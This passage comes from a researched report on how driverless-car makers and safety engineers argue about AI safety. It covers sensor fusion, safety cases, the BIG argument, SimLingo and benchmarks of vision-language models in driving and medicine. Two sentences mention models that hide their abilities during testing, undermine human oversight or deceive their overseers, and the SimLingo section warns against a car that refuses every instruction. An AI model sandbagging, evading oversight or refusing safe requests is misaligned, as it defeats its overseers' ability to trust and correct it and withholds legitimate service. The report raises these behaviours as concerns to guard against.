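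Wayve and Tesla also appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple methods given more data and computation have often overtaken methods with researchers' knowledge built in. If the same is true of driving, Waymo's extra components will eventually hold it back.

These replies are strongest against systems that plan by hand-written rules. Waymo's system no longer does, but the replies also apply to some extent to its validation layer. A driver who comes upon a burning vehicle may need to cross a solid line to get away from it, and a check that enforced traffic law too rigidly could prevent the car from doing so. Waymo would have to design the layer to allow such exceptions, and each exception makes the layer's limits less fixed.

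Part of the argument is over the term "end-to-end". Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that it describes a way of training a network, and that a network with separate modules can be trained that way, as Waymo's is. Understanding AI suggests that both sides exaggerate their differences, since Waymo's system without the sensor fusion encoder would look much like Tesla's or Wayve's. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and the company has written about training an emergency reflex that can draw on additional sensors. The substantive disagreement is over whether a driverless car needs readable intermediate outputs, several kinds of sensor and an independent check. Anguelov says there is no consensus yet on whether the learned system should be one component or several.

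Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favor Waymo, which has a head start of more than 15 years. The tenth lesson, that nothing can replace experience of driving without a human, favors it most. A newcomer can add lidar or a validation layer at any time, but it can't gain that experience until it begins driverless operation. Waymo's commercial interest is a reason to ask for the measurements behind the lesson, though it doesn't make the lesson false. Axios also leaves open the possibility that rapid advances in AI will provide a faster route.

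### Mobileye's case for separate sensors

Mobileye's main objection to end-to-end driving is mathematical. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, argue that a network trained to predict what a human driver would do next reproduces common behavior even when it is incorrect. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping, so the network learns to do the same. This objection applies to pure imitation. Developers can correct bad habits with reinforcement learning, as Waymo does with its Simulator and Critic.

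A more unusual argument concerns how to combine sensors. Suppose that a camera, a radar and a lidar each give the wrong answer with probability ε, and that their errors are independent. If engineers train a separate system for each sensor and take a majority vote, the vote is wrong only when at least two systems are wrong at once, which has probability 3ε² − 2ε³. If each sensor fails one time in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million.

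One network trained on all three sensors should eventually do at least as well, but in a simplified example from Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz it takes a very long time to get there. The radar and lidar reveal the answer directly, but the camera reveals it only when the network multiplies three inputs together. The network quickly learns to use the easy sensors, and its error rate falls to ε. It then makes so few mistakes that it gets little training signal for learning from the camera. If learning from the camera alone takes time T, the combined network stays stuck for about T/ε, which is a thousand times as long when ε is 0.001. They call this the shortcut learning problem.

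The argument doesn't apply to Tesla, which uses only cameras. It is more relevant to Waymo, whose encoder merges all three sensors inside one learned system, although Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz group Waymo's approach with their own. But the result comes from a toy problem and shows a delay rather than a permanent limit. The benefit of voting also depends on the sensors failing independently. Heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time, which would make the failure rate higher than the formula predicts.

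Mobileye calls its alternative "compound AI". It develops sensing, planning and control separately and combines their results late. Voting can settle a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but it may not settle where a lane is, because three systems may place it in three slightly different positions. Mobileye handles such cases with a primary system that proposes an answer, a guardian that checks whether it is valid, and a fallback that takes over if the guardian rejects it. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) adds that some safety principles don't need to be learned, and the company writes these into a formal model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Mobileye also runs an end-to-end network, but only as one redundant component among several.

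Mobileye also has commercial reasons for this design. It sells everything from basic driver assistance to driverless systems, and a carmaker can buy the parts that suit a particular price. Each subsystem must be very efficient for several to run on an inexpensive chip, and Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe a modified transformer that they say detects objects a hundred times faster than a standard one.

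Mobileye also keeps its VLM further from the controls than Waymo does. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) compares the model to an adult accompanying a young driver. The model advises the planner but produces no path, and Mobileye keeps generative models out of what it calls the safety loop. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, gives the example of an officer blocking a lane. The fast layer avoids hitting the officer, while the slow layer recognizes that the officer is giving an instruction. Shashua says the slow layer is not safety-critical and could in principle run in the cloud.

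That division is less clear in practice. If the officer is directing cars away from a gas leak, safety depends on understanding the instruction. Mobileye's fast layer can prevent a collision without the VLM, but avoiding a collision is not always enough to keep people safe, as with Waymo's burning vehicle.

### NVIDIA's two drivers

NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a parallel "classical safety stack" in the driving software it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The classical stack provides redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA includes it even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the company's Alpamayo model as trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026).

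A Japanese conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), describes a similar arrangement for Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA shrinks this model from 34 billion parameters to about 2 billion for use in a car. The classical and reasoning systems each propose a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. Using both systems is safer than using one only if this layer can recognize the better path. If the classical system proposed the open lane beside a burning vehicle and the reasoning system proposed a turn, the layer would need some understanding of fire to choose correctly.

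NVIDIA's reasons are more about redundancy and traceability than about whether end-to-end networks can drive well. It supplies many manufacturers, and each must satisfy regulators about its own vehicles. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that Halos Safe, a new part of NVIDIA's safety system, links simulation, track tests, road trials and fleet monitoring so that regulators can trace a safety claim to particular tests.

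NVIDIA has much less driverless experience than Waymo to support its design. When Potter wrote in October 2026, none of the European robotaxi, van and truck projects using NVIDIA's platform was yet a full commercial service on public roads. In the Mercedes CLA, NVIDIA's software provides Level 2 assistance, with a person watching the road. Mercedes has also not committed to one design. Popa (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that Mercedes will also install Wayve's system within two years, again only as driver assistance.

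## The case for proving safety separately for each use

Many safety engineers would say that no design is safe in general, because safety is a property of a whole system in a particular setting. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether Gemini or GPT is safe until someone has specified what the model will do, where it will be used, and who could get hurt.

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), robotics professor Missy Cummings imagines a drone whose vision system confidently labels a truck as a tank. The mistake may not matter on a reconnaissance flight, since an analyst can look at the image again, but it may kill the people in the truck if the drone is delivering weapons. The model, the image and the wrong label are the same in both cases, so testing the model alone cannot distinguish the harmless error from the deadly one.

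### From hazards to evidence

The engineers' argument begins with hazards, which depend on how a system is used. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, according to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). A robotaxi can block a fire engine without hitting anything, even if it correctly perceives every object around it. The hazard exists because the car drives in a city where fire engines have to get through, so studying the model's errors on labeled images would not reveal it.

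Acceptable risk also depends on the use. Engineers in many industries assign a safety function one of four integrity levels. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) lists the failure rates for each level. At the lowest level, the function may fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01 percent. A component that fails once in 500 demands is good enough for the two lowest levels but at least twenty times too unreliable for the highest. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's head of AI, applied the same reasoning to chatbots. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, he said the Pentagon would set acceptability criteria for each use, and that a chatbot explaining new battlefield technology would need to be right 99.999 percent of the time.

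Choosing such a number is partly a political decision. Khlaaf and Myers West rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to tolerate it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both.

The evidence then has to address those hazards at that level of risk. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a satellite that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To control it, the system must locate a fire to within 200 meters, raise the alert within three hours of the fire's start, and identify 95 percent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. Another hazard is that crews go to a fire that doesn't exist and are unavailable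 for a real one. The system must therefore raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

Suppose a general-purpose model scores 97 percent on a public collection of satellite images. The score suggests that the model is worth trying, and may even support the claim about finding fires. But it doesn't measure how long an alert takes to reach the ground, and it can't show that missing one fire in twenty is tolerable. A general score can therefore contribute to a safety argument but can't complete it. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft and have no test for vehicles in general.

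### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose a structure for the whole safety argument, called BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded). The argument weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, connects technical claims to social and ethical ones, and builds on established safety engineering.

The safety argument has four linked parts. An ethical argument covers who benefits and who bears the remaining risk, and rules out any arrangement in which one group bears only risk. A system argument covers the hazards of the complete product, treating the people who work with it as part of the system. Below these are two arguments about the models inside the product, one for single-purpose models and one for general-purpose models. These two connect when a specialized model builds on a general one.

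A medical example from Habli and colleagues shows why the links matter. A reinforcement-learning system recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm. The researchers counted a change as sudden if consecutive doses differed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Clinicians made such changes in 3 percent of 2,160 decisions, while the learned system recommended them in 35 percent.

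The researchers then added a penalty for sudden dose changes to the training objective. The penalty is λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0), where V is the change in dose and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. It is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows steadily above that. The researchers also gave the model information about the relative change in dose. After retraining, sudden changes fell to 8 percent on the same patient cases. That is a large improvement but still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and a doctor would have to judge whether the 170 sudden changes the model still recommended suited those patients.

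Some hazards lie outside the model. Hospital procedure may require a written prescription before a nurse gives an intravenous drug, but in an emergency a nurse may give it on a doctor's spoken order and receive the prescription later. An AI system that always required the prescription first could delay treatment even if its medical knowledge were perfect. Only someone who had studied how the ward works in practice would think to look for this hazard.

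Habli and colleagues also see a role for general evidence. Some behaviors worry them in any setting, such as hiding abilities during testing or undermining human oversight. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model does not behave this way, and then to assess its safety once the use is known. How to divide that work between the model's developer and the company deploying it is a separate problem.

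### Why testing alone is not enough

Testing the finished product in its real setting usually can't show that it is safe enough, as Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in the assurance of critical computer systems, explain. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, the best prediction is about a 50 percent chance that it will run another *n* hours without one. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To support that by testing alone, engineers would need roughly a billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, they would still need more than a century.

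The tests would also have to match real use in every relevant way, with situations drawn at random in the proportions in which they occur. The future would have to resemble the past too, but a software update can change a system's behavior overnight.

Aircraft nevertheless achieve this level of safety, because engineers examine their design and construction for faults as well as testing them. This examination makes each hour of testing much stronger evidence of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are 95 percent confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without failure justify expecting about 10*n* more.

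Learned systems lose most of this advantage. A neural network's behavior comes from millions or billions of parameters, and engineers can't yet rule out dangerous faults by inspecting them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two responses. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to build confidence in the model itself through careful training, analysis and testing. In the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favor, engineers trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that they can assure, although the two admit this is hard when the simpler system also has to perceive the road.

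Some developers of end-to-end driving accept that the conditions in which their cars operate are too varied to test exhaustively. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), by a Warwick team that includes a Wayve employee, makes this point and adopts Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed. Under this method, anyone writing a safety case must record "defeaters", meaning reasons why the argument might be wrong, and either answer each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

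### A safety case for SimLingo

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to SimLingo, a research model that drives a simulated car from camera images and follows plain-language instructions. Taking instructions creates an unusual hazard, because a passenger may ask for something dangerous.

Yu and colleagues' top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use under several conditions: the car runs in a closed loop in CARLA, a driving simulator, it senses the road with a camera, and the other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly.

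To find the sub-claims, the researchers listed SimLingo's functions and asked how each might fail in nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They rated each failure by its severity, its likelihood and how easily someone could control it, and set safety goals for the most serious. They also listed "safe events", in which the car should follow the instruction. Ordinary hazard analysis leaves these out, but they matter because a car could avoid all the dangers of obeying instructions by refusing every one, which would make it useless.

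An instruction to reverse is harmless on an empty street but could be fatal if a child is standing behind the car. The safety case for reversing therefore needs one claim that SimLingo refuses when the way is blocked and another that it complies when the way is clear. Evidence for both would come from closed-loop tests with people and objects at different distances behind the car. If the only camera faces forward, however, SimLingo can't see the child, no matter how well it understands language, and the first claim fails for a reason that a test of instruction-following would miss.

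The table gives the main sub-claims, the kind of evidence each would need before the system could carry people, and what is still missing.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo interprets camera images correctly | Rates of missed and imaginary objects in each kind of light and weather | Handling of uncertain or inconsistent perception |
| It reaches its destination | Closed-loop drives, with collisions and traffic violations counted | Drives on real roads |
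| Its commentary and its actions agree | Tests of whether the car does what it describes, for the reason it gives | An argument about explainability |
| It rejects dangerous instructions | Refusal rates for each maneuver in many traffic situations | Ambiguous or deliberately hostile instructions |
| It accepts safe instructions | Rates of wrongful refusal in the same maneuvers | Traffic in which people negotiate with one another |

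Yu and colleagues list most of these gaps as future work. Another problem is that the simulator differs from real driving. They want SimLingo to accept safe instructions partly because a car that fails to reach its destination collects penalty points, which matter only on a leaderboard. The simulated pedestrians also move randomly, while real ones make eye contact, hesitate and react to the car.

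In their procedure, the analyst also looks for evidence in existing documents about the system under study. Those documents may well report how often the car completed its routes, since researchers compete on that measure. They are less likely to report how it responded to a confused passenger at an intersection. The analyst has to avoid substituting the evidence that is available for the evidence needed to assess the hazard.

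In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings argues that relying only on simulators in weapons research could lead to catastrophic oversights. There is a precedent in self-driving cars, which sometimes brake hard for objects that aren't there and get hit from behind. Developers learned how common this was only after they had collected data on real roads.

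### Keeping general-purpose models out of some functions

Some experts go further and want to exclude general-purpose models from certain functions for now. Cummings proposes that governments ban generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate and developers have realistic places to test it. The paper extends this proposal to every safety-critical system.

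Much of its evidence is out of date. It cites experiments in which GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12 percent of attempts and found routes in about 10 percent, and today's models are far more capable. The argument about prediction holds up better. Even if errors are rare, engineers have nothing specific to fix when nobody knows where the errors will occur. If they knew that a car's vision failed in tunnels because of shadows, for example, they could fit brighter headlights.

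Cummings also doubts that human supervision can make up for this in weapons. Operators who face many false reports under time pressure become overloaded and accept the machine's recommendations without question. More accurate models would produce fewer false reports but might also give operators less reason to stay alert.

The wider ban is harder to defend than the ban on weapons. Cummings's paper described self-driving cars as free of generative AI, "at least for now". Waymo has since described a Gemini-trained component in its driving system, so the ban, taken literally, would cover it. A blanket ban is also in some tension with the principle that safety depends on the use. Someone who holds that principle can rule out a whole technology only by showing that nobody can yet produce the necessary evidence for any critical use, and a single convincing safety case would refute that claim.

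Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, raise a different objection, that generality itself adds risk. A model trained for every kind of task has more ways to fail than one trained for a single military function, and engineers must account for all of them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also argues that commercial foundation models give adversaries more ways to attack the safety-critical systems that use them. The AI Now Institute therefore recommends that armed forces build AI systems separate from commercial ones. This would require separate training as well as separate assurance, and the case for it is strongest where an enemy is actively looking for weaknesses and weaker for a hospital or a truck operator.

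Discussing negotiations between AI companies and the US Department of War, Khlaaf argues that generative models fabricate outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", and that debates about human oversight distract from this problem. But by Khlaaf's own principle, a general error rate isn't enough to judge whether a system is safe for a particular military use. The relevant figure is how often that system misidentifies a target in the conditions where soldiers would use it, and military secrecy may keep outsiders from ever seeing that figure.

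In June 2026, more than 200 groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* notes that the statement covers language models as well as dedicated targeting tools. The coalition fears that human approval will become "rubber-stamping". It objects to the speed and scale of attacks as well as to errors, so better accuracy would address only some of its concerns.

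Outside weapons, engineers have tended to say that foundation models are not yet ready for safety-critical use. *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* (USC Viterbi, 2025) reports that panelists from Qualcomm, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman agreed at a University of Southern California workshop in October 2025 that models of the ChatGPT type were not yet adequate for autonomous vehicles and drones. The panelists were judging the models of the time, and their companies had reasons to favor specialized systems.

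### Limits that developers set

AI developers restrict some dangerous uses of their models. Cummings recounts that OpenAI cut off a person who had connected ChatGPT to a voice-controlled gun. Shortly before, the defense company Anduril had announced a partnership with OpenAI to detect and respond to "potentially lethal aerial threats". OpenAI evidently did not refuse all weapons-related work, and its decisions depended on the customer and the purpose. This fits the idea that risk comes from the use, but OpenAI itself decided which uses to allow.

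Developers' formal safety frameworks mostly address dangers other than errors in a particular use. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Habli and colleagues found that its 2025 version dealt almost entirely with deliberate misuse and with models that deceive their overseers. A developer could meet all its requirements without learning how often its model recommends the wrong dose. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" for arguments with no specific application and no measurable limit on risk. A company can prevent harm by prohibiting a use, but the fact that it permits a use is not evidence that the use is safe.

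### Systems that might be safer than people

Critics of the engineers' standard can point out that there is little evidence that safety cases work. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed after their own disasters. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that companies and regulators adopted them because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that they were effective. After a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost in 2006, a review showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork.

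The method may be even harder to apply to AI. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that traditional safety cases assume a fixed design and known ways of failing. Developers of large models discover after training what their systems can do, often have no agreed right answer to test against, and may depend on a supplier that changes the model without notice. Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose continually updating the safety case as evidence arrives.

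A more serious objection is that demanding this proof may lead to avoidable deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If a driving system is safer than people but its maker can't complete a safety case, some people will die whom the system would have saved. Human drivers, meanwhile, get a license after a short test, without any hazard analysis.

The short driving test works because examiners can take a great deal for granted about people, such as the ability to recognize a bus. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software had effectively filtered out the rear section. Reversing trucks have hit other driverless cars because the cars did not back up to make room. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that average human performance is the wrong standard for AI because AI fails in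 unpredictable ways.

Strange failures are a good reason not to give a machine a human driving test, but deaths per mile is still a reasonable measure of its safety. If a fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do on the same roads, over enough miles, the total already includes deaths from its strange failures.

The public may still demand more. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although the country now has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year. They infer that driverless cars might have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. The critics' case is strongest here, because a car ten times safer than human drivers would prevent nine deaths in ten but still not meet that target.

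Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to avoid some of the delay. A developer could begin with a small fleet and enough evidence for, say, 100,000 hours of operation, instead of waiting for evidence that covers the fleet's whole lifetime. With strong prior confidence in the design, 10,000 hours of testing would provide that evidence, and each year without failures would support a larger fleet the next year. Early passengers would accept a somewhat higher but still tolerable risk. But the calculation depends on that prior confidence, which is the part developers find hardest to supply for a learned driver.

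## Whether general training carries over to driving and medicine

If broad training were enough for specialized work, a general-purpose model would drive or diagnose about as well as a model trained for the job. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking models questions about recorded traffic scenes or written medical cases, though a few have let models control a car. General-purpose models often match or beat specialized ones on the questions. Controlling a car is much harder for both, and a model's score on questions is only a rough guide to how well it will drive.

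### From questions about traffic to driving

*DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark from Tongji University, measures both abilities in the same 15 open vision-language models (VLMs), whose parameters anyone can download. Thirteen are general-purpose models with 2 to 78 billion parameters, and two had further training on driving data. The 14,000 questions cover what is in a scene, how the views from several cameras or moments fit together, and what will happen next. For example, a model may have to estimate the distance to the nearest bicycle or predict whether a car behind will slow down.

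The best model, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, scored 54.5 out of 100. The general-purpose models averaged 46.0 and the two driving-specialized ones 40.7. Size accounts for much of this apparent advantage of broad training. The specialized models have only 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger one, ReasonDrive, scored 43.1, close to the 43.5 to 45.1 scored by general-purpose models with 8 billion parameters.

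ReasonDrive's abilities are also very uneven, which its average doesn't show. It correctly predicted another road user's behavior 79 percent of the time, while no general-purpose model got above 63 percent. But it scored less than 4 out of 100 at counting the objects around the car from six camera views. Training on driving data seems to have made it very good at one useful skill but not at the others.

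The same models then drove through 100 simulated scenarios, including pedestrian crossings, merges and roundabouts. Each model received a view from the front of the car, a view from above, the car's speed and the route ahead, and had to return a steering value and a target speed. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, averaged 12.6 out of 100, and seven of the 15 models averaged less than 1.

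The scoring formula makes such low values easy to get, because it multiplies three terms:

score = route × safety × efficiency

The route term is the percentage of the route that the car completed. The other two terms run from 0 to 1. Hitting a pedestrian reduces the score to zero, hitting another vehicle multiplies it by 0.2, and hitting a fixed object multiplies it by 0.3. Any collision also ends the run. A car that completes half its route and then hits another vehicle scores at most 50 × 0.2, or 10. If it also spent a quarter of the time off the road, that maximum falls to 7.5.

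An average of 12.6 could therefore come from a few excellent drives among many failures, or from many drives that ended in a crash partway along the route, so it doesn't mean that the model completed an eighth of its trips. The formula doesn't explain all of the poor results, since a drive without mistakes would score 100. In the scenarios that required turning on a constrained road, every model averaged below 1.

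Models that answered questions better tended to drive better. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.66 between driving and questions about what is in the scene, but only 0.42 between driving and questions about what will happen next. Individual models could be far from the trend. MiniCPM-V 4.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL both scored about 45 on the questions, but MiniCPM-V scored 5.4 at driving and Qwen3-VL scored 0.9.

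One reason for the gap is that errors accumulate in a closed-loop test, whereas a wrong answer about one photograph has no effect on the next. A car that begins a turn late is in a worse position a moment later, and may face a situation that a competent driver would never have got into.

ReasonDrive, one of two specialized models in the driving test, came fourth with a score of 4.2, ahead of general-purpose models up to eleven times its size. The other specialized model came last, with 0.02. Two models are too few to show whether specialized training helps in general, and they differ from the general-purpose models in more than their training data.

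### Training one model on its weak skills

A fairer experiment compares a single model before and after it learns from driving data. The Tongji researchers took the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and identified the kinds of question on which it trailed the best model most. These included estimating distances, locating a described object, judging vehicles' relative positions, and predicting their behavior. The researchers then fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on questions of those kinds.

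The model's question score rose from 45 to 66, and its driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0, although the training included no closed-loop driving. This would have put it third among the original 15 models, ahead of general-purpose models with 32, 38 and 78 billion parameters.

Some of the improvement on questions may come from learning the expected answer format. Qwen3-VL scored 1 out of 100 at locating objects before the fine-tuning and 81 after it. The task requires pixel coordinates, so a model that recognized the object but gave its position in another form would also score close to zero. The improvement in driving is harder to explain by format, because steering a car requires a different kind of answer.

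This result partly supports both sides of the argument about training. Driving data made a large difference, as Waymo would expect, but the general-purpose model was also a good starting point, since fairly light adaptation was enough to produce the gain. The experiment used only one base model and ran each scenario once. The improvement was also uneven, with scores rising from 1.1 to 15.9 at intersections but falling slightly in roundabouts. The average of 8.0 is still below the 10 that a car could score by driving half of every route perfectly and then hitting another vehicle.

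### Whether the models look at the road

A model can get many driving questions right without using the picture. If most photographs in a test show bad weather, "yes" is usually the right answer to "Should the driver slow down?" To check for this, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 520 images and nearly 27,000 yes-or-no questions. The best accuracy was 78 percent on questions about bad weather and 80 percent on questions about junctions.

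Gangisetty and colleagues then replaced each photograph with a blank image and repeated the questions. Suppose a model scored 78 percent with the photographs and 70 percent without them. Most of its score would come from knowing which answers are common, and the photographs would add only eight points. It would do well on ordinary scenes but fail when the usual answer is wrong, for example when the light is green but someone is still crossing. With blank images, the models tested often still gave confident driving advice when they should have replied that they couldn't see anything.

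The results with photographs also showed signs of guessing. Every model did better on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, probably because the cautious answer is more often correct at night. Moondream, the weakest model on the weather questions, was right 76 percent of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 47 percent when it was "no". SmolVLM had the opposite bias, with 44 percent for "yes" and 86 percent for "no". Overall accuracy doesn't show these biases. They could lead to different accidents, because a model that answers "no" too readily will miss hazards and one that answers "yes" too readily may brake unnecessarily.

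In another test, Gangisetty and colleagues added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear photographs, and the models changed their answers in only 13 to 39 percent of cases. The researchers treat a higher rate as better, but some answers should stay the same, such as whether the photograph shows a junction or a straight road. The rate shows that Moondream, at 13 percent, barely reacts to the weather, but not how many of the other models' changes were correct.

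Finally, they reworded the questions. Rephrasing a weather question without changing its meaning had little effect on the answers. Adding a "not" reduced the accuracy of five of the six models to between 37 and 52 percent, about as good as guessing or worse. Qwen2.5-VL scored 73 percent, so small models can handle negation, but it scored only 57 percent on a second set of questions about junctions.

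A high score can also come from an unbalanced test. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, 89 percent of which contained a hazard. The models were 88 to 89 percent accurate at detecting whether a hazard was present, but a program that always answered "yes" would score 89 percent. They identified the main type of hazard less than 40 percent of the time. InternVL3, the most accurate of the three at judging severity, recognized none of the 58 most severe cases.

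Al Maruf and colleagues also found that the models chose exactly the right set of defensive actions less than 2 percent of the time. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a model that recommended slowing down and keeping its distance would get no credit if the reference answer also included preparing to brake. The reference answers came from four undergraduates, and other careful drivers might have chosen differently.

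### Confidence when the camera is impaired

An uncertain model is less dangerous if it signals its uncertainty, because the car could then slow down or hand over to another system. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured the accuracy and confidence of three general-purpose and two driving-specific models. They chose models with no more than about 10 billion parameters because a car has limited time and computing power. They then added glare, fog, motion blur or lens smears to the images.

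Even on clean images, neither the general-purpose nor the driving-specific models were consistently better. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which is designed to plan a car's path, did worst on questions from French driving theory tests, with 45.5 percent. The best general-purpose model, Qwen3.5, got 55.8 percent. On questions about the objects around a car, Alpamayo did best with 50 percent, the general-purpose models got 38 to 44.5 percent, and DriveFusionQA, the other driving-specific model, came last. Alpamayo's results make some sense, since planning a path depends more on knowing where things are than on remembering the highway code. But answering questions is a side function for such a model, and neither score measures how well it drives.

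Glare had the largest effect on the general-purpose models. Qwen3.5's accuracy on the object questions fell from 42 to 30 percent. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose from 50 to 63 percentage points. The gap grew by about as much as accuracy fell, so the model was apparently as confident with glare as without it.

Alpamayo, the driving-specific model, was much better calibrated, with an error of 19 points on clean images and 22 with glare, but this advantage is limited. Mammen and colleagues also tested whether the model's uncertainty was higher when it was wrong. Given one right answer and one wrong answer on clean images, Alpamayo's uncertainty was higher for the wrong one 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A car couldn't rely on that measure to decide when to ignore the model.

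### Frontier models at the wheel

All the models in these driving studies are open, and many are small. The largest general-purpose models are far more capable, so these scores do not show the limit of what general training can achieve. The small models are still relevant, because developers have to shrink a model before it can run in a car.

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) tested four frontier models in a real car. They fitted a 2022 Toyota Corolla with an off-the-shelf driving computer and marked out a 127-meter course with cones in a parking lot. The models received images from the car's cameras and set the steering, speed and duration of each command. The top speed was 3.5 meters per second, or about 8 miles per hour. The car could keep moving while a model generated its response, and a safety driver was ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts within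 a single conversation, so it could learn from earlier mistakes.

| Model | Furthest point reached | Attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | Second |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | Third |
| Grok 4.6 | 11% | Second |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | Did not improve materially |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covered 49 percent of the course on its first attempt and later completed it. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it was not specifically trained to drive. It learned how the car responded to its commands within a few minutes, the sort of flexibility that supporters of general models expect. Claude Fable 5.1 also improved a great deal on its third attempt. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol described their mistakes accurately after each failure but then drove in much the same way.

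Astra took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to reach the finish, averaging less than half a meter per second. Ramabadran and colleagues note that a sixteen-year-old can drive such a course in well under a minute. Their measure of progress was also lenient, since it counted any point within 4 meters of the middle of the course, and a car that far to one side on a public road would usually be in another lane. Eight of the 11 attempts ended before the car got through the first turn.

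The models mistook which side of a line of cones they should be on, and they acted on images that were already out of date. This delay supports Waymo's decision to keep its VLM out of split-second control. A faster model would reduce the delay, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions of their best performers. Each model had only one series of attempts, and each used its own company's software, which may have affected the ranking.

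None of these studies tested the driving models that Waymo and Wayve use on public roads. Wayve's and Waabi's own trials show that a model trained on driving can transfer to new cities and trucks, but they didn't compare it with a general-purpose model. A frontier model trained on Wayve's data might still beat both.

### Reading medical images

Medicine has more direct comparisons, because researchers can often test a general-purpose model against a medical version of the same model. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, compared 18 models on 12 public collections of X-rays, eye scans, skin photographs and other images.

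For diagnosis, they measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Suppose a model gives every X-ray a score for how likely it is to show a disease. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 50 percent is no better than chance, and 100 percent means that the model always scores the X-ray with the disease higher.

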